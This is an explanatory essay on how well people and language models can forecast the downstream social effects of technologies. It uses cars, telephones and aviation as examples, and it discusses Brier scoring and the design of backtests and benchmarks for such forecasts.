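# Can language models forecast the second- and third-order societal effects of new technologies?

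## What are second- and third-order effects?

A second-order effect of a technology or policy is a change caused by its direct effects, and a third-order effect is a change caused by the second-order effect. Cars made travel faster, so people moved further from their work (a second-order effect), and shops then followed them out of town (a third-order effect). Governments and companies want to predict these effects, and some now ask for predictions from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

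These terms are much older than today's chatbots. Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp (1969) wrote *Second-order consequences*, about the impact of technology, for an American Academy of Arts and Sciences committee on space and society. A few years later, an article in the magazine Radical Software called for someone to work out the first-, second- and third-order effects of cable communications on cities. By then, tracing such effects was becoming a small profession called technology assessment, which advises governments on what new technologies may do to society.

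### The car, and where the counting starts

A first-order effect is what follows directly from using a technology or applying a policy. A second-order effect is a change in behaviour, markets or institutions in response to a first-order effect. A third-order effect is a change that follows from a second-order effect. "Downstream effects" refers to second- and third-order effects together.

The first-order effect of the car is that a trip across town takes minutes instead of an hour. The second-order effects begin when people act on that. A family can keep a job in the city and buy a house where land is cheap, so commutes lengthen and suburbs grow. A third-order effect is the retail park at the edge of town, which appears once enough households live in the suburbs that shops want to be near them and need parking for customers who drive. Schools and local taxes change too. In the United States,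 property taxes pay for a good part of schooling, so when a family moves across the city line, the city loses some of its tax base to the suburb. The suburb can then build new schools, while the city has less money to maintain its old ones.

Economists have measured the middle of this chain. American central cities lost 17 percent of their population between 1950 and 1990, while metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72 percent. These figures alone don't show that highways caused the shift, since road builders may have favoured places that were already spreading out. To address this problem, *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) uses the planned routes of the interstate system, and estimates that each new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18 percent. It also estimates that central cities would have grown without the interstates. *Urban Transport Expansions,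 Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies* (Baum-Snow, 2011) finds that highways moved homes outward considerably more than they moved jobs, which roughly fits the story about commuting.

An effect's order depends on which technology one starts from. The suburb is a second-order effect if one starts from the car. *Generating Social Impact Scenarios* (Jones, 1972), a methods paper for technology assessors, starts from man-made fabrics and reaches the suburbs at the seventh of nine steps. Clothing makers use less cotton, sales of American cotton fall, and unskilled black workers in southern cotton fields lose their jobs and move to northern cities. Welfare costs there rise, the cities run into financial crises, white residents leave for the suburbs, non-white residents gain political influence, and northern cities elect black officials.

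An effect's order also depends on how many steps we count in the causal chain. The suburb is a second-order effect if we count it as the next step after faster travel, but a fifth-order effect if we count the developer buying a farm, the bank lending the money and the council laying the sewer as separate steps in between. Order is therefore a rough measure of distance, and two forecasters may assign different orders to the same effect even if they agree about everything else.

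More importantly, each link is explicit enough to dispute. Jones's most developed example traces what might happen if the United States raised the compulsory retirement age for federal civil servants from 70 to 75. It has eleven links, each with a probability, a direction, a size and a delay. One link is that fewer old people move to Florida. Jones noted that a fuller version would go on to include weaker demand for golf equipment and stronger demand for winter clothing. A reader who doubts the Florida link can reject it and keep the rest.

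Indirect, unintended, unforeseen and slow are four different properties of an effect, though people often say "indirect" when they mean one of the others. Suburbs were an indirect effect of the car, but house builders foresaw and intended them. Road deaths are a direct effect that nobody intended, and they soon became predictable. Smog is a direct chemical product of car exhaust and sunlight, but people had been driving for about half a century before Haagen-Smit worked this out in Los Angeles in the 1950s. Indirect effects can also be very quick, as when shoppers stock up the weekend before a new sales tax starts.

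An effect can be unforeseen in two ways. Either nobody thinks of it, or people think of it but get its direction wrong, as many engineers and officials did in the 1950s when they expected urban highways to revive downtowns.

### Why foresight fails

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the classic account of why deliberate action has results that nobody expected. Two of its five reasons are ignorance, when the relevant knowledge does not exist or would take too long to gather, and error, typically from assuming that what worked before will work again. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider what follows. Or their basic values may demand the action regardless of its consequences, which can later weaken those same values. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and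 thrift produce wealth, and wealth undermines thrift.

The last reason is that a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx forecast that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Partly because of such forecasts, workers organised, which slowed the process Marx had described.

More information cures ignorance and some error, but it helps much less when someone does not want to consider the consequences. Self-defeating predictions also make forecasters hard to grade, because a warning that people heed will look like a mistake afterwards. Even so, Merton thought that no blanket verdict for or against planning was justified.

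### The arithmetic of a chain

Even a forecaster with none of these failings has to multiply the probabilities of the links in a chain of effects. If a chain has three links, and each has a probability of 0.7 given that the one before it has happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34 percent. The chain as a whole is unlikely even though each link is more likely than not.

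If ten such chains are independent and each fails with probability 0.657, all ten fail with probability 0.657^10, or about 0.015. At least one therefore comes true with a probability of about 98.5 percent, and on average between three and four do. This means that some downstream effect can be close to certain even when each particular one is unlikely.

A person who writes down ten plausible chains of effects and later points to the one that came true has given almost no evidence of foresight, because at least one of the ten would come true 98.5 percent of the time.

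Longer chains are less likely to hold. If each link has a probability of 0.7, a chain of nine links, the length of the fabrics example, has a joint probability of about 4 percent. To reach 34 percent, each link would need a probability of about 0.89. Adding detail to a story can only lower its probability, though it often makes the story easier to believe.

The sums above assume that the chains have nothing to do with each other, and real ones usually do. Suppose all ten chains begin with the same event, say that most households buy a car. If that event fails to happen, all ten chains fail together. The chance for any single chain is the same as before, but the chance of getting at least one changes a lot:

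| Ten chains of three links, each link at 0.7 | A given chain comes true | At least one of the ten comes true |
|---|---|---|
| All chains independent | 34% | 98.5% |
| All ten share their first link | 34% | 70% |
| All ten succeed or fail together | 34% | 34% |

Shared causes make the future lumpier: either the car catches on and a great deal follows, or it doesn't and nothing does.

Several routes can also lead to the same outcome. City centres lost residents because highways made distant homes practical, and also because noise and fumes made homes beside the new roads unpleasant. If three independent routes each have a 34 percent chance of producing an outcome, the chance that it happens is about 71 percent. An outcome can therefore be easier to forecast than the route that leads to it.

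Feedback, where an effect acts back on its own cause, can raise or lower the probability of the whole chain. Cars made it possible to spread shops and homes over a whole metropolitan area, and *The Road to Autopia*, an essay on the car in American culture, describes how that spread then made the car a necessity. A loop like this can give a weak link a second chance to occur. If every link in the three-link chain gets a second independent chance at 0.7, the probability of each link rises to 0.91 and that of the whole chain to about 0.75.

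Other loops work against the original effect. Traffic jams are a good example, because the speed of cars leads to jams, which then slow the cars down. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl remarked in 1968 that a good story should predict the traffic jam rather than the car, a line that The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* traces to Isaac Asimov. Similarly, better fuel economy makes driving cheaper per mile, so people drive more. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, this "rebound effect" can cancel up to a third of the fuel savings.

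Jones knew that the eleven one-way links were too simple, and thought a realistic version might need 50, 100 or more, with arrows running in both directions and outside factors that strengthen or weaken each link. Nobody has reliable probabilities for a diagram like that, so the 34 percent is best read as an illustration of how confidence shrinks along a chain, not as an estimate for any real chain.

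### Why people want the advice early

Downstream effects are hard to predict, but waiting for them to appear makes a technology harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people could change a technology easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. His short summary, quoted by a contributor to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive.

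Collingridge's example was also the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that the design and use of cars would have been easy to change in 1908, when no one could have predicted the air pollution or social changes they would cause. Decades later, those effects were obvious, but whole cities depended on cars.

Collingridge concluded that societies should give up on early prediction and prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to fix. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his related arguments, including those for keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few huge ones.

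Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much of it to buy still requires predicting roughly how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. This objection seems right to methodical planners and sceptics alike. Croy also points out that ignorance has degrees. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car in 1908, because people had already lived with cars for most of a century.

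*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that history refutes the dilemma in its extreme form. Industrial democracies have brought many pollutants under control, often because the way they did harm was familiar even though the technology was new. In the article's words, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Control is hard when the harm depends on how people, firms and governments respond, especially when the technology has many possible uses, like the smartphone. On this account, the dilemma is worst for second- and third-order effects. Early advice about them would be very valuable even if it were only somewhat better than guessing.

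### Language models and the scoring of forecasts

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a June 2026 cutoff has almost no information about that July unless it can search the web. But its training data include a century of writing about how cars changed cities, so it may answer a question about the car's effects well by recalling that writing rather than by forecasting.

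When a model is asked what a technology will lead to, it usually writes a list of consequences, which is hard to grade. Probability forecasts, such as "there is a 70 percent chance that this will happen by 2035," are easier to grade. One measure of their quality is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen.

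The usual overall measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

For the three-link chains, a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities and says 34 percent each time can expect a score of about 0.23, hardly better than someone who always says 50 percent. A forecaster who finds every step plausible and says 70 percent can expect about 0.35, which is much worse than always saying 50 percent. To score really well, a forecaster has to predict which chains will hold, and calibration alone does not require that.

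Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. Scenario planners instead prepare an organisation for several contrasting futures and deliberately assign no probability to any of them. (Jones's "scenarios" do carry probabilities.) Brier scores require probabilities, so researchers have to evaluate a model that helps with scenario planning in some other way.

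## How well have people foreseen the social effects of technology?

People have forecast new technologies poorly, and their effects on society even worse. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

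General technical knowledge was at best weakly associated with accuracy, and knowledge of the specific field was not associated with it at all. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change.

John J. Carty, who became chief engineer of AT&T, foresaw the telephone's technical development better than its social effects. Elon University's *1870s – 1940s*, a history of the telephone, quotes his suggestion in 1891 that people might one day telephone without wires. He also expected a telephone system that covered the whole world, and both predictions came true. But he expected the worldwide system to push everyone towards a common language and so into "one brotherhood" as well.

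Part of the gap may exist just because an effect can't happen unless the technology arrives first. A forecaster could understand society perfectly well and still score badly on effects because the technology never arrived. Forecasting the effects of a technology that already exists is somewhat easier than what Wise's forecasters had to do.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to futurology, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds graded each one on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). A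 forecast passed if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave the highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and lasers. They gave the lowest marks to human hibernation, digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

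Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. It isn't quite clear what they meant, but they gave odds of up to five to one in favour (about 83 percent) to a second list of "less likely" innovations, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have put each of the first hundred above 83 percent. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to each of a hundred events, of which 45 happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent.

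The average combines very different results across fields. Albright's judges passed about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication, but half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The Bell Labs abstract of Albright's paper lists these fields, which include "Lifestyle".

Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already getting cheaper and more capable in 1967, and that the trend continued. When a trend is that steady, a forecaster can misjudge its rate and still foresee its main effects. Suppose the cost of a calculation halves every two years, so that over 32 years it falls by a factor of about 65,000. A forecaster who assumes a halving every two and a half years would predict a factor of about 7,000. That is too low by a factor of nine, but the forecaster would still expect computers to become cheap enough for every office. *An examination of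 factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though nothing in its data explained why. Albright's explanation is therefore plausible, but nobody has really tested it.

Social effects seldom follow a steady curve like this. Computing costs kept falling because thousands of engineers and firms worked to lower them, but nobody works to push the length of the average commute in one direction. It rises when people move to cheaper land, levels off when the roads fill, and may fall if employers let people work at home.

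Some social quantities change steadily, and people forecast those about as well as they forecast technology. Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports, all of which looked at least ten years ahead. About 35 percent came true at roughly the right time, with 41 percent for population, 37 percent for technology and under 20 percent for the economy. But a population trend doesn't show how the car affected population. To forecast a technology's effect, one has to predict how it will change existing trends, and extending those trends doesn't help with that.

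In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those that came from asking experts. This fits with Fye et al., who found that quantitative methods were more accurate for technology. I put less weight on the 16 percent because all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, and some of them described things that seemed to exist already.

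### The telephone

The most thorough study of how people foresaw a technology's social effects is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) copied Pool's method and describes it. Pool collected 186 predictions made over 65 years and sorted them by whether they were about a use for the telephone, a change in society, or both.

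People foresaw many of the telephone's social effects. Elon University's list, drawn from Pool's book, includes less business for the post office, new kinds of jobs, more flexible work, a decline in the art of writing, changes in how armies fight, and people moving out of the cities. But forecasters also predicted opposite effects, so some of them would be right whatever happened. They expected the telephone to help both the police and criminals. The journalist Graham Rayman lists other predictions that it would strengthen the bonds between citizens or weaken local ties, and that it would give a repressive government a line into every home or let people criticise the government more freely.

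The forecasts about cities were the most accurate. Some people thought the telephone would let businesses and households spread out. By 1902 others were arguing that it had made skyscrapers practical, because managers no longer had to be at street level to do business. Cities both spread out and grew taller. The two claims are compatible because a telephone makes it easier to be away from the people one deals with, whether they are thirty floors down or ten miles away. People had been using telephones for a quarter of a century by 1902, so the argument about skyscrapers was partly observation.

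The telephone didn't defeat crime, bring world peace or end regional accents, although people had predicted all three. The hope that it would defeat crime came mostly from journalists and reformers, rather than from telephone engineers or the police. Victims could use a telephone to call for help at once, but the forecast didn't account for burglars using telephones too.

Telephone companies failed to foresee that people would use the telephone to chat. For decades they sold it as a tool for business and household errands, and many managers regarded social calls as a misuse of the line.

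Pool found that the best forecasts came from people who thought about the technology and its market together. Alexander Graham Bell did this in an 1878 letter to investors, which described wires running from homes and shops to a central office that could connect any two of them. Bell had to explain what customers would pay for as well as what the equipment could do. Asking who will pay is also a good way to start forecasting social effects, since a technology can't change the habits of people who never get it.

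A more basic problem is that historians don't agree on what effects the telephone had. According to Rayman's summary of *America Calling* (1992), Claude Fischer thought it impossible to prove that any of the grand effects had occurred. In his view, Americans used the telephone "to more vigorously pursue their characteristic ways of life." If he is right, many of these predictions can't be checked against a known outcome, and Pool's verdicts on them are judgements about history as much as about forecasting.

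### Ogburn's aeroplanes

Pool's forecasters mostly wrote down one idea at a time, but the sociologist William Ogburn tried to be systematic. *The social effects of aviation* (Ogburn, Adams and Gilfillan, 1946) covers, in 755 pages, how aircraft would affect 21 areas of life, including population, the family, cities, religion, crime and farming.

It began with population, and predicted that aviation would probably reduce births slightly. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted in Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, explains that families had put off having a child to afford a car, so some would presumably do the same to afford an aircraft.

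Every step in this chain is sensible except the first. Families never bought aircraft in large numbers, so the later steps had no basis. The same is true of any other effect in the book that depended on private flying, however carefully Ogburn reasoned about it. Many others also assumed that families would adopt aircraft as they had adopted cars. American Heritage describes magazine articles that promised a "family car of the air" and commuters who would fly home to the countryside.

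The word "slightly" also makes Ogburn's prediction hard to test. American births rose sharply after 1946, but that doesn't refute him, because they might have risen slightly more without aircraft. Demographers would have struggled to detect an effect that small even if half the country had learned to fly.

Dominick Pisano, a curator at the Smithsonian's air museum, has a much higher opinion of the book. In *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*, he credits Ogburn with a number of insightful predictions and calls the book a voice of restraint when the industry's promoters were wildly optimistic. Both views can be true. Ogburn was more sober than the people selling aeroplanes, but his forecasts shared a false premise that a checklist of 21 areas couldn't correct. In a 1947 article excerpted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*,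 Ogburn himself warned that much can go wrong between the patenting of an invention and its use.

Gilfillan, who helped with the book, had predicted in 1912 that by 1930 people would have a "home theatre" that let millions watch the same performance. The idea was right, but television took a couple of decades longer to reach most American homes.

### Social scientists in the pandemic

Nobody systematically scored these forecasters' predictions, but *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) did this for a large group of scientists. In May 2020, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts of how American society would change over the next twelve months. They could choose from twelve monthly measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, political polarisation, and bias about race and gender. Each team received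 39 months of past data.

This exercise did not involve technology and covered only a year, but it was close to a test of forecasting second-order effects. A pandemic had just begun, and the teams had to predict how people would respond. The organisers chose these measures partly because earlier research suggested that disease or isolation might affect them.

The organisers compared the teams of scientists with 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods. The methods were the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those seen in the past. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did better on four measures (life satisfaction, polarisation and two kinds of gender bias) but not on the other eight. They beat all three statistical methods on only one of the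 twelve measures.

Requiring the scientists to beat all three methods is harsh, since nobody in May 2020 could know which would turn out best. The scientists beat the average of the three methods on three measures, which is still not many.

A second tournament, in November 2020, drew 546 forecasts from 120 teams, this time for six months ahead. The scientists now beat all three methods on five measures, and beat the methods' average on seven. But their error on polarisation was about twice that of a straight-line forecast.

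The forecasts seem to have improved mainly because the teams now had data from the pandemic itself. To check this, the organisers compared forecasts for the same six months by people who entered both tournaments. They measured error as a multiple of the typical pre-pandemic error from guessing that next month would be the same as this month. It fell from 2.54 to 1.99. So the scientists got better once they could see how people were responding, which is information that someone asking for early advice doesn't have.

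Their original forecasts had mostly started from the last few data points and stayed close to them. Society then changed abruptly, and in many cases began to return gradually to its earlier state. As a result, the forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the last six, although one would normally expect accuracy to fall over time.

About half the teams used no data model and relied on theory or intuition. In the first tournament, these teams did not do significantly better than the public, while the teams that modelled the data did. Simple models beat complicated ones. A team's confidence had no relation to its accuracy. Having published research on the topic helped, which seems to conflict with Wise, but it accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy.

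### Are the scores fair?

Many predictions are too vague to grade. Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995 and decided not to mark them right or wrong, because most were impossible to measure. For example, an engineer named Bob Smith predicted that by 2015 violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be "a permanent feature of the cultural landscape," and it's hard to say what would prove him wrong. The predictions that could be graded tended to be about numbers of users. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed a billion by 2000, and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf said 300 million by the end of the decade, which was much closer. But these are forecasts of adoption, not of how all those users would affect society.

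Mullins had the same trouble and could check only 435 of 761 usable forecasts. The scoring rules also excluded causal forecasts, the kind that matter for downstream effects. They removed only a handful of forecasts for being causal or for using words like "perhaps", so the reports can't have contained many that anyone recognised as causal. Strict scoring therefore leaves mostly forecasts about things that statisticians count. Wise found that effects are harder to forecast, so this sample probably makes the human record look better than it is.

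Some judges score predictions more leniently than others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent accuracy for his own predictions, while a sceptic who checked a list that admirers cite in his support judged 7 percent correct. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports that expert judges gave the predictions for 2020 that it examined an average accuracy of 0.76, though an average can include credit for forecasts that were only half right.

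Albright's judges also differed a lot in how many forecasts they accepted. They agreed most about plainly worded items and least about ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". But the pass rule was fairly strict, since a forecast failed if seven judges said "Okay" and one said "Not Yet". Mullins used different rules on 32 forecasts from the same book and passed 12, or 37.5 percent. Lenient judging can't explain why fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts passed under two quite different procedures.

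How accurate a forecast seems also depends on when it is judged, especially if the effects are slow. In 1992 the writer Tom Forester, quoted by Elon University, argued that the evidence did not support the idea that computers and telecommunications would dramatically change economic and social life in the home. That was reasonable at the time, but it looks much less so now that so many people shop, bank and work from home.

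The objection about famous authors applies most strongly to Ogburn and to collections of silly predictions. Bell picked one sentence out of 755 pages because it was funny. Caslon Analytics has a long list of such predictions and warns that some of the best-known ones are not genuine. Thomas Watson of IBM, for instance, never forecast a world market for five computers. His son told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had hoped for five orders for a new machine and had received 18.

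Even real quotations lose context as people repeat them. In the list, William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, says in 1878 that Britain doesn't need the telephone because it has plenty of messenger boys. In the longer version that Elon University prints, he compares Britain with the United States and says that a shortage of servants had forced Americans to adopt such devices. This is the kind of market argument Pool recommended, and Britain did adopt the telephone much more slowly than the United States.

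Selection bias is a smaller problem in the other evidence. *The Year 2000* was famous long before anyone scored its forecasts. Open Philanthropy, the funder that commissioned Mullins's study, chose the reports to be scored partly for their rigour, which should if anything have raised the success rate. The pandemic tournaments avoid the problem completely, because the teams signed up before anyone knew the outcomes.

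### What would a fair human baseline be?

A hit rate alone can't show how well people have foreseen the social effects of technology, because it depends on how bold the predictions are. Anyone can reach 100 percent by predicting only near-certainties. Muehlhauser makes this complaint about Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent hit rate. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred innovations were, so we can't tell whether 45 percent was impressive.

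For a fair baseline, people should answer the same questions as the model, on the same date and with the same information, and give probabilities. They should be free to use past data, since this is what separated the better teams from the public in 2020. It makes sense to include ordinary people, whose answers can be averaged; specialists in the subject; and forecasters with a proven record, of whom superforecasters are the most demanding choice. The questions should also separate a technology's adoption from its effects, for example by asking what will happen if half of households own it. Otherwise a forecaster like Ogburn gets no credit when he is wrong about adoption, and we can't tell whether the rest of his reasoning was sound.

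The baseline should also include a forecast of no change and a simple trend line. Both are easy to produce, and most of the social scientists in 2020 failed to beat them. A model that only matches the average expert on social change may therefore be no more accurate than a trend line.

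## How can foresight about slow social effects be tested?

A retail park may open thirty years after the first commuters buy cars, but people who want advice from a language model today cannot wait that long to find out whether it is good. Researchers can test forecasts sooner in four ways. In a backtest, they ask the model about an old technology whose effects they already know. In a prospective test with early indicators, they record forecasts now and check them against early signs of the slow effect. They can also ask conditional questions, such as "If this law passes, will rents rise by more than 10 percent in five years?" Or they can use a simulated world, which can run through a century in an afternoon.

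| Design | Wait for the answers | Could the model already know them? | Can it show what caused the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | None | Yes | Only where historians or economists have worked it out |
| Early indicators | Months or years | No | No |
| Conditional questions | Until the law passes or fails, then a few years more | No | Only with many similar cases |
| Simulated world | Hours | No, if the world is new | Yes, but only for that world |

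### Early signs, conditions and invented worlds

Good early indicators are hard to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, calls proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". The paper suggests also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. These scores are available immediately, but they reward people for sharing any mistake the whole panel makes.

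A good indicator is one whose result would change the long-range forecast a lot. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that delivery drones will close a third of a country's village shops by 2050, and an even chance that drones will carry a tenth of rural groceries by 2030. The grocery question is well worth asking if reaching that share would raise the shop forecast to 50 percent and missing it would lower the forecast to 10 percent. If the forecast would only move to 31 or 29 percent, the 2030 result would be almost no help in predicting what happens by 2050.

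In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues had experts build small networks of such questions about the risks of AI. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, then invited anyone to answer the most informative ones (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). The main question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. Four others serve as nearer-term indicators. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* (2010) describes another way to find indicators, called backcasting, in which planners imagine a future and work backwards to the events that would have to come first.

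But a model that gets the 2030 question right has only forecast grocery deliveries. Forecasting the downstream effect means predicting whether those deliveries will lead shops to close, and nobody can score that prediction until 2050. Similarly, someone in 1910 could have predicted the car sales of 1920 very well without foreseeing retail parks.

Conditional questions would have been fairer to Ogburn, because a forecast doesn't count if its condition is never met. But a conditional forecast is not a forecast of what the law or technology will cause. Cities are more likely to adopt a congestion charge when their traffic is already getting worse, so a forecaster can consistently believe that the charge reduces traffic and that traffic is more likely to rise in cities that adopt it.

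One way to test conditional forecasts is to ask about many places at once. Suppose 40 cities vote on a congestion charge and 15 adopt it. Testers can then score the "if it passes" forecasts in those 15 cities and the "if it fails" forecasts in the other 25. A better test compares cities that narrowly passed the charge with cities that narrowly rejected it. These cities should be much alike apart from the result, so the charge probably explains most of the later difference in traffic, and testers can check whether the model predicted that difference. This works for laws, but new technologies are rarely adopted by close votes.

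Simulated worlds are the best way to isolate causes, because a tester can run the same world with and without railways and see exactly what the railways changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) and *CivWorldBench* (2026) both test forecasting in simulated worlds, the latter using Freeciv, a free strategy game about building civilisations. But these worlds follow only the rules their programmers wrote. If no rule lets cheap travel affect where people live, no suburbs will appear, and a forecaster who predicts them will be marked down even if the prediction would be right for real cities. The CivWorldBench paper warns that performance on the benchmark "does not validate policy recommendations for human societies."

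Only a backtest can score a long, real chain of effects from start to finish without a long wait, but it's also the easiest design to get wrong.

### A backtest, step by step

A test would be fairer if it drew technologies at random from a list written before the outcomes were known. Most people would instead start with the car, the telephone and the internet, which all succeeded enormously, so a model that predicts huge social change for everything would score well. Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations would be a good source, since fewer than half of them had arrived by 2000.

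Next, the testers have to set the date from which each technology's effects are forecast. A later date makes the task easier. A forecaster in 1908 would have had to imagine most of the car's effects on cities, while one in 1925 could have read about some of them in the newspaper. A simple rule, such as using the first year in which one household in a hundred owned the technology, stops testers from picking whichever date is convenient.

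Every forecaster should get the same packet of evidence from before that date, with prices, sales figures, newspaper articles and perhaps a few advertisements. Whoever assembles the packet should not know the answer key. Otherwise they may include the one obscure article that turned out to be right, which is a form of what *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls feature leakage.

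The packet can't remove what a model learned in training. Telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove it either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Vintage models, like the one in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), avoid most of this problem. But *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that such models can't yet compete with commercial ones at free-form writing, which this test requires.

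The forecasters then write their lists, which should be free-form because thinking of the effects is a large part of the task. A question like "will the car move shops out of town?" gives away most of the answer. For each effect, the forecasters should give a probability and state who will change what, in which direction, by when and through which steps, in enough detail for someone to check. "Cars will transform shopping" is too vague, but a historian could check "By 1960, a fifth of retail sales in large American cities will have moved to the outskirts, because customers will want to park."

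Human panels should do the same task, but hindsight can bias their answers as well as the models'. A historian, for example, can't forget that cars helped suburbs grow. One solution is to use technologies whose history few people know. Most people can list the car's effects from memory, but they would have to reason about those of the milking machine. For famous technologies, the best human comparison may be predictions made at the time, such as those Pool collected about the telephone. That comparison is loose, because those people didn't get the same packet or a request for twenty effects.

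Finally, someone has to match the lists to the answer key, and vague items match too easily. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had this problem in a similar test. Each system read a research community's papers up to a certain date and listed up to five ideas the community might pursue next. A judge model then compared these ideas with later papers. The small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1. Their forecasts were also rated broader in a later assessment made without reference to the outcomes, though Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much this had raised their scores. In a backtest on technologies, raters could grade how specific each item is before anyone sees the answer key, and discard the vaguest.

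The choice of judge model also matters, since a model might prefer answers worded like its own. *BackTrend* (2026), which tests whether models can spot the early signs of a growing research topic, sensibly used a judge from a different model family than both the systems under test and the model that helped build the answer key.

### Scoring the lists

In an invented example, a model lists 20 effects of some technology. The answer key holds 12 effects, and 6 of the model's items match them. Precision, the share of the list that matched, is 6/20, or 0.30. Recall, the share of the key that the model found, is 6/12, or 0.50.

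Recall counts every effect equally, so predicting a new kind of cinema scores as much as predicting the growth of suburbs. A panel can correct for this by dividing 100 importance points among the 12 effects before seeing anyone's list of predictions. If the six effects the model matched carry only 30 of the points, its weighted recall is 0.30 rather than 0.50, because it found mostly minor effects.

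The table also includes a more selective model and shows what could happen if the first model's list had no length limit.

| Invented example, key of 12 effects | Listed | Matched | Points matched | Precision | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 | 6 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| More selective model | 8 | 4 | 55 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| First model with no limit | 100 | 11 | 97 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

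A planner would probably want the selective model, although its plain recall is the lowest of the three. The model in the last row has excellent recall, but 89 of its 100 items are noise. Testers should therefore fix the length of the list, or at least report precision alongside recall. They should also report second- and third-order effects separately, because a model could get decent recall from the easy ones close to the technology.

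An item that doesn't match the key may still be correct. Suppose judges look into the first model's 14 unmatched items and find that 4 of them did happen because of the technology. Precision rises to 10/20, or 0.50. Adding the 4 effects to the key brings it to 16, so recall rises to 10/16, or about 0.63. But checking only one model's items would bias the key towards that model, so the judges should pool the unmatched items from all the models and people, and check them without knowing who wrote each one.

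### Did the technology cause it?

An effect belongs in the answer key only if the technology helped to cause it, which is often very hard to establish. The link between highways and suburbs is one of the better-studied cases. American central cities lost 17 percent of their population, but Baum-Snow estimates that they would have grown by about 8 percent without the interstates. The estimated effect of the highways is the gap between those two numbers, about 25 percentage points, so a key that recorded only the 17 percent loss would understate it.

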